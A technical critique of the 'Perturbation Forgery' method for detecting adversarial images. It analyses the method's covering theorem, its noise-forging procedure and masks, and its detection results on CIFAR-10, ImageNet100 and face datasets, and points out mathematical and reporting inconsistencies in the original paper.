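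The formula is for ordinary Gaussians, not the truncated ones assumed earlier. Ignoring the truncation is harmless in this example, since cutting both curves off at 4/255 reduces the distance to about 0.07. Switching from $W_1$ to $W_2$ is also harmless, because $W_1$ is never larger than $W_2$ and the largest single difference is never larger than the Euclidean distance. The second bound therefore also holds under the measure that makes the first bound correct.

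### What else satisfies the bound

The $2\epsilon$ bound in Theorem 1 assumes only that adversarial noise stays within the budget. The proof doesn't use the classifier or require the noise to fool it, so the bound applies to any noise within the same budget. For example, adding a random amount between −4 and 4 levels to every value of a photograph makes it slightly grainy, and the classifier will nearly always label it as before. Yet this random noise is also within $2\epsilon$ of FGSM's noise.

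Zero noise, which leaves a natural image unaltered, also satisfies the bound. If one attack always adds 4 levels to a single-pixel picture and another always subtracts 4, the two attacked pictures are 8 levels apart, the most the bound allows, but each is only 4 levels from the original. So a natural image can be closer to either attacked version than those versions are to each other.

Suppose a detector's average score is 0 for natural images and 1 for FGSM images. FGSM changes no value by more than $\epsilon$, so the score must be able to change by at least $1/\epsilon$ per unit of distance. If it is no steeper than that, the second definition of $W_1$ limits the difference between the average scores for FGSM and another attack to 2, because their images are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. The other attack's average could then be anywhere from −1 to 3. That range includes 0, the average for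 natural images, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the detector will distinguish the other attack's images from natural ones.

The same reasoning would be useful if attacks were much closer to one another than to natural images. If another attack's images were only $0.2\epsilon$ from FGSM's, that detector would give them an average score between 0.8 and 1.2, and would probably catch most of them. One would have to measure real noise to find out whether attacks are that close, because a bound that depends only on the budget can't show it.

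The bound does not cover physical attacks. A sticker can turn a black pixel white, so the budget would have to be the full brightness range. At that budget, the ball around FGSM's noise would contain every possible change to a picture, including replacing it with a photograph of something else.

### The open covering

Wang and colleagues derive three corollaries from the theorem. All distributions within distance $r$ of a known attack's noise form an open ball, written $\mathcal{P}_r$ here. This ball contains all the adversarial distributions ($\mathcal{P}_a \subset \mathcal{P}_r$). Every subset of the ball has a finite open covering, meaning a finite family of open sets that together contain it.

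The claim about the ball restates the definition of a ball. The claim that it contains every attack is true if $r$ is larger than $2\epsilon$, by the first half of the theorem, but then the ball also contains zero noise and harmless random noise.

The claim about coverings is also true, but it holds for any set in any metric space, because the whole space is open and covers every subset. Here the single ball $\mathcal{P}_r$ is enough. The printed proof instead lists the members of the subset as if there were finitely many and surrounds them with small balls. This leaves out infinite sets, but the one-set covering works for them too. Natural images, grainy photographs and adversarial images all have open coverings, so the existence of one gives no reason to expect that a detector will generalise.

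A useful covering would have to include the attacks and leave out the natural images, which is far more demanding. An attack could add one fixed pattern of +4s and −4s to every picture, and a CIFAR-10 image allows $2^{3072}$ such patterns, or about $10^{925}$. Measured by the largest single difference, any two patterns are $2\epsilon$ apart and each is $\epsilon$ from zero noise. A ball centred on some noise within the budget leaves out zero noise only if its radius is at most $\epsilon$, and a ball that small can hold only one of the patterns. Covering them all would therefore take about $10^{925}$ balls. Real attacks probably need far fewer, because almost none of these patterns would fool a classifier, but the proof doesn't use that fact and so gives no smaller number.

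From the corollaries, Wang and colleagues draw what they call the core idea of the paper. They generate many altered copies of the known attack's distribution,

$$\mathcal{N}\left(\mu+\epsilon_{\mu i},\,(\sigma+\epsilon_{\sigma i})^2 I_d\right), \qquad i = 1, 2, \dots, n$$

with the shifts $\epsilon_{\mu i}$ and $\epsilon_{\sigma i}$ drawn at random, and state that as $n$ grows without limit the copies form an open covering of $\mathcal{P}_a$. Strictly speaking, they don't. Each copy is a single distribution, a point in the space, and an open covering consists of open sets. One could repair this by drawing a small ball around each copy, but then everything depends on whether those balls reach the noise of real attacks.

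Gaussian copies may not come very close to noise like FGSM's. If each value of a CIFAR-10 picture is equally likely to be +4/255 or −4/255, the nearest Gaussian of any mean and standard deviation is about 0.52 away, by the same $W_2$ measure that gave 0.22 for the two Gaussians. Zero noise is 0.87 away. Truncation reduces the 0.52 only to about 0.50. More copies can cover the family of Gaussians more fully, but they can't close the gap between that family and the noise of the attack it started from.

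A detector doesn't necessarily need that gap to close. In SPAD's experiments, a network trained on point-wise random noise caught FGSM images almost perfectly, even though the training noise, unlike FGSM's, wasn't limited to two values. The covering argument doesn't explain why a detector should ignore this difference but still notice the difference between noise and no noise.

### Evidence from six starting attacks

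Wang and colleagues also tested this idea. If one attack's noise can stand for the rest, it shouldn't matter much which attack a detector starts from. They built six detectors for CIFAR-10, starting from FGSM, BIM, PGD, DIM, MIM and NIM, and tested each on all six attacks. Every detector had an AUROC of 1.0000 on its own starting attack and between 0.9935 and 0.9987 on the other five.

The FGSM row looks like a copying mistake. Its scores on BIM, PGD, DIM, MIM and NIM (0.9951, 0.9938, 0.9952, 0.9966 and 0.9985) are identical to those listed for SPAD in another table in the supplement. That table lists Perturbation Forgery with FGSM as the starting attack separately, with scores from 0.9947 to 0.9980. The conclusion holds either way, because all of these scores are above 0.99.

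So the choice among these six hardly matters, and a defender can use FGSM because it needs the least compute. The result is weaker as evidence for the theory, because all six attacks leave similar noise, and an ordinary network trained on real FGSM faces had already recognised PGD and DIM without any altered distributions. The comparison also omits TIM, which that network missed about half the time. A harder test would start from TIM or a generator-based attack such as CDA and check whether the detector still recognised FGSM.

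Generator-based attacks are the more serious problem for the theory. Their noise belongs to $\mathcal{P}_a$, so the altered copies of FGSM's distribution should already cover it. But in practice Perturbation Forgery needs an extra step that confines its noise to edges and salient areas.

The theory also predicts poorly which attacks will be hard to detect. On CIFAR-10, a detector that started from FGSM at 4/255 had an AUROC of 0.9998 on PGD at 8/255 and 0.955 on PGD at 2/255. If difficulty depended on distance from the starting attack, PGD at 8/255 should be the harder one to detect, because 2/255 is closer to 4/255. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fainter noise is too far from the starting noise, but they also mention a simpler explanation, that stronger noise is more obvious.

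Another result casts doubt on how much the covering helps, at least for closely related attacks. The limits on the random shifts determine how far the copies stray from FGSM's distribution, yet changing them had little effect on the detection of PGD. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the covering forms whatever the limits are, provided there is enough data. But when the limits are narrow, the copies all stay close to FGSM's distribution, however many there are. It seems more likely that PGD's noise is similar enough to FGSM's for the detector to catch it without any covering.

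They also plot the noise of unseen attacks and forged noise with t-SNE, a method that turns long lists of numbers into points on a flat map and tries to keep near neighbours together. They report that the forged noise covers the attack noise apart from a few outliers. That suggests some resemblance, but t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances between groups. The plots also include no harmless noise, so they don't show whether the forged noise would cover that too.

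### A different model of the noise

If the Gaussian assumption were significantly hurting detection, a better model of the noise might improve it. Wang and colleagues tried the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which describes directions. They scaled each list of noise values to length 1, giving a direction $v$ with probability density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,\mu^\top v)$. Here $\mu$ is the average direction and $\kappa$ controls how tightly directions cluster around it. When $\kappa$ is zero, all directions are equally likely.

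On CIFAR-10 the new model had a higher AUROC than the Gaussian for four of nine attacks and a lower one for five. The largest difference was 0.0024, for VNIM, a variant of NIM. When Wang and colleagues repeated the Gaussian version with five random seeds, the standard deviation of the AUROC for VNIM was 0.0017, so even this difference could be due to chance. They conclude that a Gaussian is sufficient.

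It may well be sufficient for these attacks, but the comparison is a weaker test than it seems. In 3,072 dimensions, lists of independent values drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and equal variance all have nearly the same length, to within one or two per cent. Almost all the variation is in their direction, which is what the von Mises–Fisher distribution describes, and single values from either model follow a curve very close to a bell curve. Noise restricted to $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ would have been a more informative alternative, because FGSM produces noise of that shape.

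## How Perturbation Forgery makes its training images

Perturbation Forgery runs an attack only once, before training starts. Wang and colleagues use FGSM to collect adversarial noise, summarise the noise with a mean and a covariance matrix, and discard the adversarial images. They then train the detector on natural photographs, adding noise to half of them. This noise is drawn using randomly altered versions of the mean and covariance. The covering argument motivates the random alterations, but the procedure never uses the theorem's bound, so the method may work well even if the proof does little to explain why.

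The procedure has seven steps, and steps 3 to 7 repeat for every batch of training images:

1. Attack 1,000 natural images with FGSM and subtract the originals, which leaves 1,000 noise images.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the noise.
3. Shift the mean and the covariance by random amounts.
4. Draw fresh noise from the shifted distribution for half the images in the batch.
5. Erase this noise everywhere except on strong edges in prominent parts of the image.
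6. Add what remains to the image and label the result adversarial.
7. Train a neural network to tell the altered images from the untouched ones.

### Fitting a distribution to FGSM's noise

FGSM needs a classifier to attack. Wang and colleagues use ResNet-50 for ImageNet photographs, Wide ResNet-28 for CIFAR-10 and ArcFace for faces. They write each noise image as one long list of values, $z_k$, and compute

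$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} z_k, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\left(z_k-\hat\mu\right)\left(z_k-\hat\mu\right)^\top$$

where $N$ is the number of lists. The mean $\hat\mu$ is the average noise at each position. The diagonal of $\hat\Sigma$ gives the variance at each position, and the other entries record which values tend to rise and fall together, such as the red and green of one pixel. This model is richer than the one in the theorem, which assumes that all values are independent and equally variable.

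Suppose FGSM had produced only two noise lists, (4, −4) and (4, 4). Their mean is (4, 0). The first value never changes, so its variance is 0. The second has a variance of 16, or a standard deviation of 4. Any noise drawn from this distribution has exactly 4 as its first value, and its second value follows a bell curve around 0.

So before the random shifts, forged noise can vary only in the ways the examples did. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so its noise could vary in 3,072 independent directions, but $N$ examples can vary in at most $N-1$ of them. That is about a third of the directions with 1,000 examples and about 3% with 100.

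Wang and colleagues trained detectors for CIFAR-10 with different numbers of examples and tested them on PGD at 4/255.

| Noise images used | AUROC on PGD |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.828 |
| 250 | 0.937 |
| 500 | 0.987 |
| 750 | 0.992 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 2,000 | 0.995 |

They conclude that about 500 examples are enough. The small drop at 2,000 could easily be chance, since the AUROC for PGD has a standard deviation of 0.001 across random seeds. The poor result with 100 is more interesting, because SPAD scored 0.994 on the same test with noise that its designers never fitted to any attack. SPAD's point-wise noise is independent at every pixel, so it varies in all 3,072 directions. Perhaps a detector that trains on too few patterns learns only those, and variety matters more than a close resemblance to FGSM.

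Another experiment suggests that the details of the fit matter little. Wang and colleagues fitted the distribution to noise from CIFAR-10 and used it to train a detector on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes with 1,300 photographs each. For nine attacks, the detector's AUROC was within about 0.003 of that of a detector trained with a distribution fitted to noise from ImageNet100. A defender could therefore compute the mean and covariance once and reuse them.

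### A new distribution for every batch

For batch $i$, the method shifts the fitted values to

$$\hat\mu_i = \hat\mu + \alpha_i m_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma_i = \hat\Sigma + \beta_i V_i$$

Here $m_i$ is a list of random numbers and $V_i$ is a matrix of them, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The multiplier $\alpha_i$ is drawn uniformly from between −3 and 3, and $\beta_i$ from between 0 and 0.005. In the example with two values, if $\alpha_i$ is 1.5 and $m_i$ is (0.4, −1.2), the mean moves from (4, 0) to (4.6, −1.8).

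Wang and colleagues don't give the units of these limits. The only sensible reading seems to be levels on the scale from 0 to 255, since a shift of 3 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be three times the full range of brightness. If so, the mean moves by about 1.7 levels at a typical position, which is substantial next to a budget of 4. The variances change far less. FGSM noise at 4/255 has a variance of about 16, and adding 0.005 raises the standard deviation from 4 to 4.0006. The copies of FGSM's distribution therefore differ almost entirely in their means.

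The covariance formula also has a mathematical fault. A covariance matrix must be symmetric, because the first value varies with the second as the second varies with the first, and it can't have a negative variance in any direction. A matrix of independent random numbers satisfies neither condition. In the example, the first value has a variance of 0. If the matching entry of $V_i$ is −1 and $\beta_i$ is 0.005, that variance becomes −0.005.

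This would happen in practically every batch. With 1,000 examples, the fitted noise has zero variance in at least 2,073 of the 3,072 directions, and adding a random matrix will almost certainly make some of those variances negative. An easy fix is to average the random matrix with its mirror image, which makes it symmetric, and then add about 0.4 to every variance to offset the largest negative value expected. That would raise the standard deviation of FGSM's noise only from 4 to about 4.05. But the paper doesn't describe a fix, so anyone reproducing the method has to compare the formula with the code that Wang and colleagues released.

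### Why the noise comes in small tiles

The covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of noise values, so it grows quickly with the size of the picture. A colour picture 256 pixels square has 196,608 values, and its covariance matrix has nearly 39 billion entries. At four bytes each, they need about 155 gigabytes, far more than the 24 gigabytes on each graphics card that Wang and colleagues used. They therefore model noise only for squares of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values and need a matrix of about 38 megabytes. To cover a picture 256 pixels square, they draw 64 such squares and lay them side by side.

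Small tiles also make better use of the examples. A thousand noise images vary in at most a third of the directions possible for a tile, but in only about 0.5% of those possible for a full picture.

Building the noise from tiles has two drawbacks. Noise in one tile is independent of noise in the next, so the model can't represent a pattern wider than 32 pixels, such as noise that follows the outline of a dog. All 64 tiles also share the mean $\hat\mu_i$, so the same faint pattern repeats across the picture in an eight-by-eight grid. A network could in principle learn to detect this repetition, which no real attack produces. But the pattern changes with every batch, and a detector that relied on the grid would fail on real attacks.

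It isn't clear how the 32-pixel examples come from larger pictures. Cutting a square out of the noise is more plausible than shrinking it, because cutting would preserve the noise's pixel-level pattern. Shrinking the noise from 256 pixels on a side to 32 would average 64 values into one, which would reduce the standard deviation from 4 to 0.5 if +4 and −4 were equally likely and independent. The question doesn't arise for the detector that borrowed its noise from CIFAR-10, because those pictures are already 32 pixels square. Face pictures from LFW are 112 pixels square, or three and a half tiles across, so the method must trim some tiles to fit.

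### Which samples to keep

After drawing a list of noise $z$, the method checks how likely it was. The printed rule keeps a sample if

$$p(z) < \gamma_p$$

where $p$ is the probability density. But Wang and colleagues describe $\gamma_p$ as a threshold that excludes samples with a low likelihood, and this rule excludes those with a high one. Wang and colleagues had printed the same rule and the same description in the first version of the paper. One possible source of the confusion is *VOS*, which they cite for the Gaussian model, because that method keeps unlikely samples on purpose.

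The value of the threshold is also uncertain. The list of settings gives $\gamma_s$ as 0.05 for "sample control" and then as 0 for the mask, so the first is presumably a misprint for $\gamma_p$. But 0.05 makes no sense as a density here, because for 3,072 independent values with a standard deviation of 4, even the most likely list has a density of about $10^{-3075}$. The printed rule would therefore accept every sample, and the rule in the description would reject every one. Perhaps 0.05 is a proportion, such as the least likely 5% of samples.

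The contradiction probably has little effect on the detector. In so many dimensions, the likely and unlikely samples usually differ in overall strength by only a few per cent, so they look much alike.

The lack of a limit on the noise is more likely to matter. The theory assumes Gaussian noise cut off at the budget, but the algorithm never cuts it off. With $\alpha_i$ at 3, the shift in the mean raises the share of values that change by more than the budget from 26% to about 37%, and about 9% change by more than twice the budget. Some of the training noise is therefore stronger than any attack with that budget could produce. SPAD's experiments showed that training on strong noise can leave a detector unable to recognise faint noise, so cutting off the noise at the budget might improve detection of weak attacks.

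### Confining the noise to edges

Noise drawn in this way covers the whole picture, as FGSM's does. Most generator-based attacks leave little noise in smooth background, so the method uses a mask to erase forged noise there. The mask combines three maps of the natural image:

- A saliency map, from a network trained to outline the salient object.
- A Grad-CAM map, which uses a classifier's gradients to find the regions that contribute most to its label.
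- A Sobel map, from the edge filter that SPAD also uses.

Noise stays at a pixel if the saliency map or the Grad-CAM map marks it, and the Sobel map marks it too:

$$\mathrm{Mask}(x) = \left[\mathrm{Map}(f_s(x);0)\,\cup\,\mathrm{Map}(f_c(x);125)\right]\cap\mathrm{Map}(\mathrm{Sobel}(x);100)$$

Here $f_s$ gives the saliency map and $f_c$ the Grad-CAM map. $\mathrm{Map}(a;\gamma)$ subtracts the threshold $\gamma$ from each entry of $a$ and clips the result to between 0 and 1. If the maps hold whole numbers from 0 upwards, the result is 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise, which matches Wang and colleagues' description of the function as binary. If the saliency map instead ran from 0 to 1, its threshold of 0 would leave fractions, and the noise would fade out gradually.

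Take a picture of 3 by 3 pixels in which every row has the brightness values 100, 110 and 180. For a vertical edge like this one, the Sobel value is four times the difference between the pixel's right and left neighbours. At the centre that is 4 × (180 − 100) = 320. Where a pixel lies on the border, we repeat its own value in place of the missing neighbour, which gives 40 in the left column and 280 in the right. Suppose the three maps are

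$$f_s=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&200\\30&220&240\end{pmatrix},\quad f_c=\begin{pmatrix}20&60&90\\80&150&125\\90&120&130\end{pmatrix},\quad \mathrm{Sobel}=\begin{pmatrix}40&320&280\\40&320&280\\40&320&280\end{pmatrix}$$

The saliency map marks the right pixel of the middle row and all of the bottom row. Grad-CAM adds the centre pixel. The Sobel map excludes the left column, where no value exceeds 100. The mask and one possible draw of noise are then

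$$\mathrm{Mask}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\eta=\begin{pmatrix}5&-2&3\\-4&6&-3\\1&-5&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The pseudo-adversarial image is $\hat x = x + \hat\eta \otimes \mathrm{Mask}$, where $\otimes$ multiplies matching entries. The top row stays at 100, 110 and 180, the middle row becomes 100, 116 and 177, and the bottom row becomes 100, 105 and 182. The upper two pixels of the edge stay clean because they are in the background, and the bottom-left pixel stays clean because it is in a smooth area. Two of the four changes exceed a budget of 4.

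The Sobel threshold of 100 is fairly easy to pass if the method uses the raw Sobel values, because a vertical edge then passes when the pixels on either side of it differ by more than 25 levels. SPAD used a lower threshold of 50 for its colour patches but kept only a small random share of the pixels that passed, while Perturbation Forgery keeps them all.

### What the mask contributes

To test the mask, Wang and colleagues removed one map at a time and measured the AUROC for five generator-based attacks on ImageNet100.

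| Mask | CDA | TTP | M3D | Diff-Attack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.988 | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| Without saliency | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.932 | 0.920 | 0.914 |
| Without Grad-CAM | 0.986 | 0.951 | 0.926 | 0.903 | 0.906 |
| Without Sobel | 0.987 | 0.724 | 0.698 | 0.523 | 0.555 |

Without the Sobel map, the detector does little better than guessing on the two diffusion attacks. It does better on CDA, whose noise is more evenly spread. Wang and colleagues explain that, without the Sobel step, the forged noise becomes too dense for the detector to focus on local noise.

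But density can't be the whole explanation. SPAD scored about 0.89 on both diffusion attacks in the same tests. For ordinary photographs, its designers had used only point-wise and block-wise noise, neither of which is confined to edges. If Wang and colleagues ran it the same way, training on dense noise can produce a score much higher than 0.52. The difference may come from block-wise noise, which had some success on the make-up attacks and has no deliberate equivalent in the forged noise.

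The experiment also doesn't separate two effects of the Sobel step, which leaves fewer noisy pixels and places them on edges. Comparing the Sobel mask with one that has the same number of pixels scattered at random would show whether the edges matter.

Removing either of the other two maps, saliency or Grad-CAM, lowers the AUROC by less than 0.02. Wang and colleagues say that the regions the maps mark are somewhat complementary. But they didn't remove both at once, so the Sobel map might do nearly as well alone. That would be useful to a defender, because saliency and Grad-CAM each require running a separate network on the training images, whereas the Sobel operator is simple arithmetic.

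None of these tests used a gradient-based attack. Gradient-based attacks add a lot of noise to smooth background, but the detector never trains on noise there because the algorithm masks every forged image. It still recognises these attacks, presumably because their noise also covers the edges.

### Training the detector

The detector is an XceptionNet, which SPAD also uses, and Wang and colleagues train a separate one for each dataset. In each batch, they add forged noise to half of the images and leave the rest unchanged. They train the network with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, for ten passes through the data on two graphics cards, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0002.

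The paper doesn't give the batch size, which determines how many shifted distributions the detector trains on. With 64 images per batch, one pass through ImageNet100's 130,000 photographs would use about 2,000 distributions, and ten passes would use about 20,000.

The order of the steps is also unclear for ImageNet100. Wang and colleagues resize the photographs to 256 pixels square, crop them to the central 224, and enlarge them to 256 again. Enlarging mixes neighbouring pixels, which slightly blurs any noise already present. If forged noise was added after this step and real attacks before it, the detector would train on sharper noise than it receives in use.

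After training, the detector takes an image and returns a score without computing a mask, running an attack or querying the classifier it protects.

### Choosing the settings

Wang and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the choice of limits for the random shifts. They started with limits of 1 for the mean and 0.001 for the covariance, then raised both in small steps until the results seemed close to the best, at 3 and 0.005. However, these limits hardly affect the detection of PGD. This is unsurprising for the covariance, since 0.001 and 0.005 are both negligible next to a variance of 16. Wang and colleagues report no such test for generator-based attacks.

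The thresholds for the Grad-CAM and Sobel maps matter much more. Changing them markedly affected the detection of M3D and Diff-PGD. Noise spills into smooth areas if the thresholds are too low, and if they are too high, so few pixels keep their noise that the result no longer resembles an attack.

This weakens the claim that those attacks were unseen. The detector did not train on M3D or Diff-PGD images, but Wang and colleagues measured how the thresholds affected detection of both attacks, and they don't mention using separate attacks to choose them. If they chose 125 and 100 because those values worked well on M3D and Diff-PGD, the scores on these attacks somewhat overstate how well the detector handles unseen ones. A defender facing a new generator would have to set the thresholds without any examples from it.

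The budget of the initial FGSM attack is easier to choose. Starting from 2/255 instead of 4/255 raised the AUROC on PGD at 2/255 from about 0.95 to 0.99 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100. On PGD at 4/255, starting from 2/255 lowered the AUROC slightly on CIFAR-10, from 0.997 to 0.994, and barely changed it on ImageNet100. Using both budgets gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every strength tested, from 2/255 to 8/255. Wang and colleagues recommend training across a range of budgets. The extra attack adds almost no computation because FGSM takes a single step.

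## Detection results when the attacker ignores the detector

Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests in the gray-box setting, where the attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. Perturbation Forgery detected gradient-based attacks very well and scored highest on every generator-based attack, though sometimes by a very small margin. It failed on pictures unlike its training images, and no published test seems to measure how often it flags harmless noise or compression.

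The test for each attack generally used 1,000 adversarial images and 1,000 natural ones. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 4/255, except for those without a per-pixel limit, such as stickers. The photographs came from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100, and the faces from LFW, CelebA-HQ and Makeup, a collection of 635 portraits with and without make-up.

### Gradient-based attacks

Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on ImageNet100 against eleven attacks that Perturbation Forgery was not trained on. These include PGD and related attacks, AutoAttack, and BPDA+EOT, which is designed for defences that hide or randomise their gradients. The table gives each detector's lowest and highest AUROC across the eleven attacks, and its running time.

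| Detector | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.875 | 0.978 | 1.80 |
| LiBRe | 0.857 | 0.977 | 2.56 |
| SPAD | 0.981 | 0.989 | 4.56 |
| EPS-AD | 0.991 | 1.000 | 396.81 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.986 | 0.994 | 4.85 |

EPS-AD scored higher than Perturbation Forgery on eight of the eleven attacks, and on all nine tested on CIFAR-10. Perturbation Forgery's largest lead on the other three was 0.002 AUROC, which could be chance because its scores on ImageNet100 had a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.003 across five random seeds. So EPS-AD is more accurate at detecting gradient-based noise, but it takes about 82 times as long. A million images would take Perturbation Forgery about 13 hours and EPS-AD about 46 days.

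SPAD, which doesn't fit its noise to any attack, scored only 0.007 below Perturbation Forgery on average on ImageNet100, and 0.001 below on CIFAR-10. Fitting the noise to FGSM therefore seems to help very little here. SPAD reaches almost the same scores without building a covering, so the scores are weak evidence for the covering argument, although Wang and colleagues take theirs as confirmation that the noise distributions of different attacks lie close together.

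### Generator-based attacks

The advantage of Perturbation Forgery is clearer on attacks that use a generator or a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues added four baselines that detect images made by neural networks: CNN-Detection, LGrad, Universal-Detector and DIRE. DIRE measures how well a diffusion model can reconstruct an image. The table gives the AUROC on ImageNet100.

| Detector | CDA | TTP | M3D | Diff-Attack | Diff-PGD |
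|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Detection | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| LGrad | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Universal-Detector | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| DIRE | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| SPAD | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| EPS-AD | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Perturbation Forgery's AUROC is higher than the next-best detector's by 0.058 on TTP and by 0.02 or slightly more on CDA and M3D. On the diffusion attacks, it leads Universal-Detector by only 0.002 on Diff-Attack and DIRE by only 0.008 on Diff-PGD. Both leads could be due to chance, since an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.006 with 1,000 images of each kind. However, Universal-Detector does badly on Diff-PGD and DIRE trails by 0.06 on TTP, so no other detector matches Perturbation Forgery on all five attacks.

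The comparison is a little unfair to the four detectors of synthetic images. Wang and colleagues used them as originally trained, to recognise entirely synthetic pictures, whereas an adversarial image is mostly a real photograph. This makes DIRE's steady scores of 0.90 to 0.91 more impressive. It would be interesting to know how well DIRE could do after training on forged noise.

Wang and colleagues give no success rates, so it is also unclear how many of the test images were successful attacks. CDA's generator, for example, was trained to fool ResNet-152, while the attacks they ran themselves on ImageNet targeted ResNet-50. As with SPAD's test faces, the scores are weaker evidence of protection if many of the attacks failed.

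### Why EPS-AD scored below 0.5

An AUROC below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rank natural images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, describes an AUROC of 0 as an inverted ranking. Suppose three natural images have suspicion scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and three adversarial images have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The adversarial image scores higher in only one of the nine pairs of a natural and an adversarial image, so the AUROC is 0.11.

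EPS-AD's score of 0.15 on Diff-PGD is far from chance, since it means that EPS-AD rated the natural photograph as more suspicious than the Diff-PGD image in 85% of pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the uneven noise that generators produce, but noise that a detector can't find should give a score near 0.5, as it did for Diff-Attack. A more likely reason is that EPS-AD uses a diffusion model to measure how typical an image is, and Diff-PGD passes its images through a diffusion model. This may make EPS-AD score them as more typical than real photographs. Zhou and colleagues also describe EPS-AD as vulnerable to diffusion-based attacks.

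Reversing EPS-AD's scores would raise its AUROC on Diff-PGD to 0.85 but lower it on PGD from 0.999 to 0.001. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't tell whether to reverse them. Flagging images with unusually high or low scores might catch both attacks, but each threshold would add false alarms.

### Faces, stickers and glasses

The face tests cover TIPIM, two make-up attacks that use generators, and three physical attacks. For each attack, this table gives the AUROC of Perturbation Forgery, SPAD and the best of the other detectors that Wang and colleagues tried.

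| Attack | Perturbation Forgery | SPAD | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIPIM | 0.989 | 0.926 | 0.965 (EPS-AD) |
| Stickers | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.974 (LiBRe) |
| Glasses | 0.9999 | 0.924 | 0.926 (EPS-AD) |
| Masks | 0.9999 | 0.986 | 0.999 (LiBRe) |
| AdvMakeup | 0.976 | 0.966 | 0.633 (ODIN) |
| AMT-GAN | 0.922 | 0.897 | 0.882 (He and others) |

Perturbation Forgery's largest improvement over SPAD is on the glasses attack. Its lead on TIPIM is less certain, because SPAD's own paper reports a score of 1.00 on that attack. Its lead on AdvMakeup is only 0.01 and comes from the smallest collection, so it may be due to chance. AMT-GAN is the hardest attack to detect, although Perturbation Forgery does somewhat better on it than SPAD.

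The detector could have earned its near-perfect scores on physical attacks by flagging anything that covers part of a face, since a sticker or mask changes a face far more than noise of 4/255 does. Testing it on ordinary sunglasses, surgical masks and face paint would check this, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test. They also don't describe printing the stickers and photographing people wearing them, which would add blur and changes of lighting.

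### How many attacks it catches at 1% false positives

Wang and colleagues give detection rates at a fixed false positive rate only for gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10. At a threshold that flagged 1% of natural images, the detector caught from 97.6% (DIM) to 98.7% (MIM) of adversarial images, depending on the attack. These rates are close to those in the earlier example, where one image in 1,000 was adversarial and only about 9% of flagged images were adversarial.

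The paper also reports accuracy at the network's default threshold of 0.5, and these figures don't quite fit with the detection rates at 1% false positives. At the default threshold, the detector labelled 98.6% of natural images correctly and flagged the other 1.4%. A threshold that flags more natural images can't catch fewer adversarial ones, yet the accuracy for BIM is 96.5% at the default threshold, compared with a detection rate of 98.0% at 1% false positives. PGD, RFGSM and DIM show the same mismatch. Perhaps the figures come from different natural images or different training runs. Either way, they are uncertain by about two percentage points.

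For ImageNet100 we can only estimate detection rates roughly from the AUROC, by assuming that the scores of natural and adversarial images follow two bell curves with the same spread. At 1% false positives, the AUROC of 0.991 for PGD then corresponds to catching about 85% of attacks, and the AUROC of 0.922 for Diff-PGD to about 38%. These estimates may be too low, since the same method gives 93% for PGD on CIFAR-10, where the measured rate was 98%. Even so, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 probably misses a large share of attacks at any threshold that keeps false positives low enough for a busy service.

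### Attacks fainter than the training noise

A detector trained on noise forged with FGSM at 4/255 does worse on weaker attacks. Its AUROC for PGD at 2/255 was about 0.95, which by the bell-curve estimate means it would miss nearly half of those attacks at a 1% false positive rate. On stronger attacks, at 6/255 and 8/255, its AUROC was above 0.995 on both datasets.

Attacks at 2/255 can be very effective against deepfake detectors. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) describe their entry in a contest to make fake faces that deepfake detectors classify as real. They generated 1,002 faces and altered each by at most 2/255, using the gradients of 12 detectors. Those detectors classified between 83% and 100% of the altered faces as real. Five more groups of detectors that were not used in the attack classified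 between 89% and 100% as real.

Training on FGSM noise at both 2/255 and 4/255 largely fixes the problem, but Wang and colleagues tested no attack below 2/255. EPS-AD still scored 0.96 on PGD at 1/255 in its designers' tests. The mixed-budget figures cover only PGD, so they don't show whether this training helps with faint noise from a generator.

### Other classifiers and other pictures

Perturbation Forgery transfers well between classifiers. Wang and colleagues fitted the noise to FGSM images made on Wide ResNet-28, then tested the detector on adversarial CIFAR-10 images made on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The AUROC was between 0.993 and 0.999 for all nine attacks. Detectors that use the classifier's features, such as LID, can do much worse when the classifier changes, but Perturbation Forgery uses only the image. But all three networks are closely related. Vision transformers, which process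 an image in square patches, might leave noise with a different pattern.

Detectors transfer much less well between image datasets. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.43 on ImageNet100, slightly worse than guessing. It had presumably learned how noise stands out against the texture of CIFAR-10's tiny images, whereas Wang and colleagues prepared the ImageNet100 images at 256 by 256 pixels. That would explain scores near 0.5, but not scores below 0.5 for all nine attacks.

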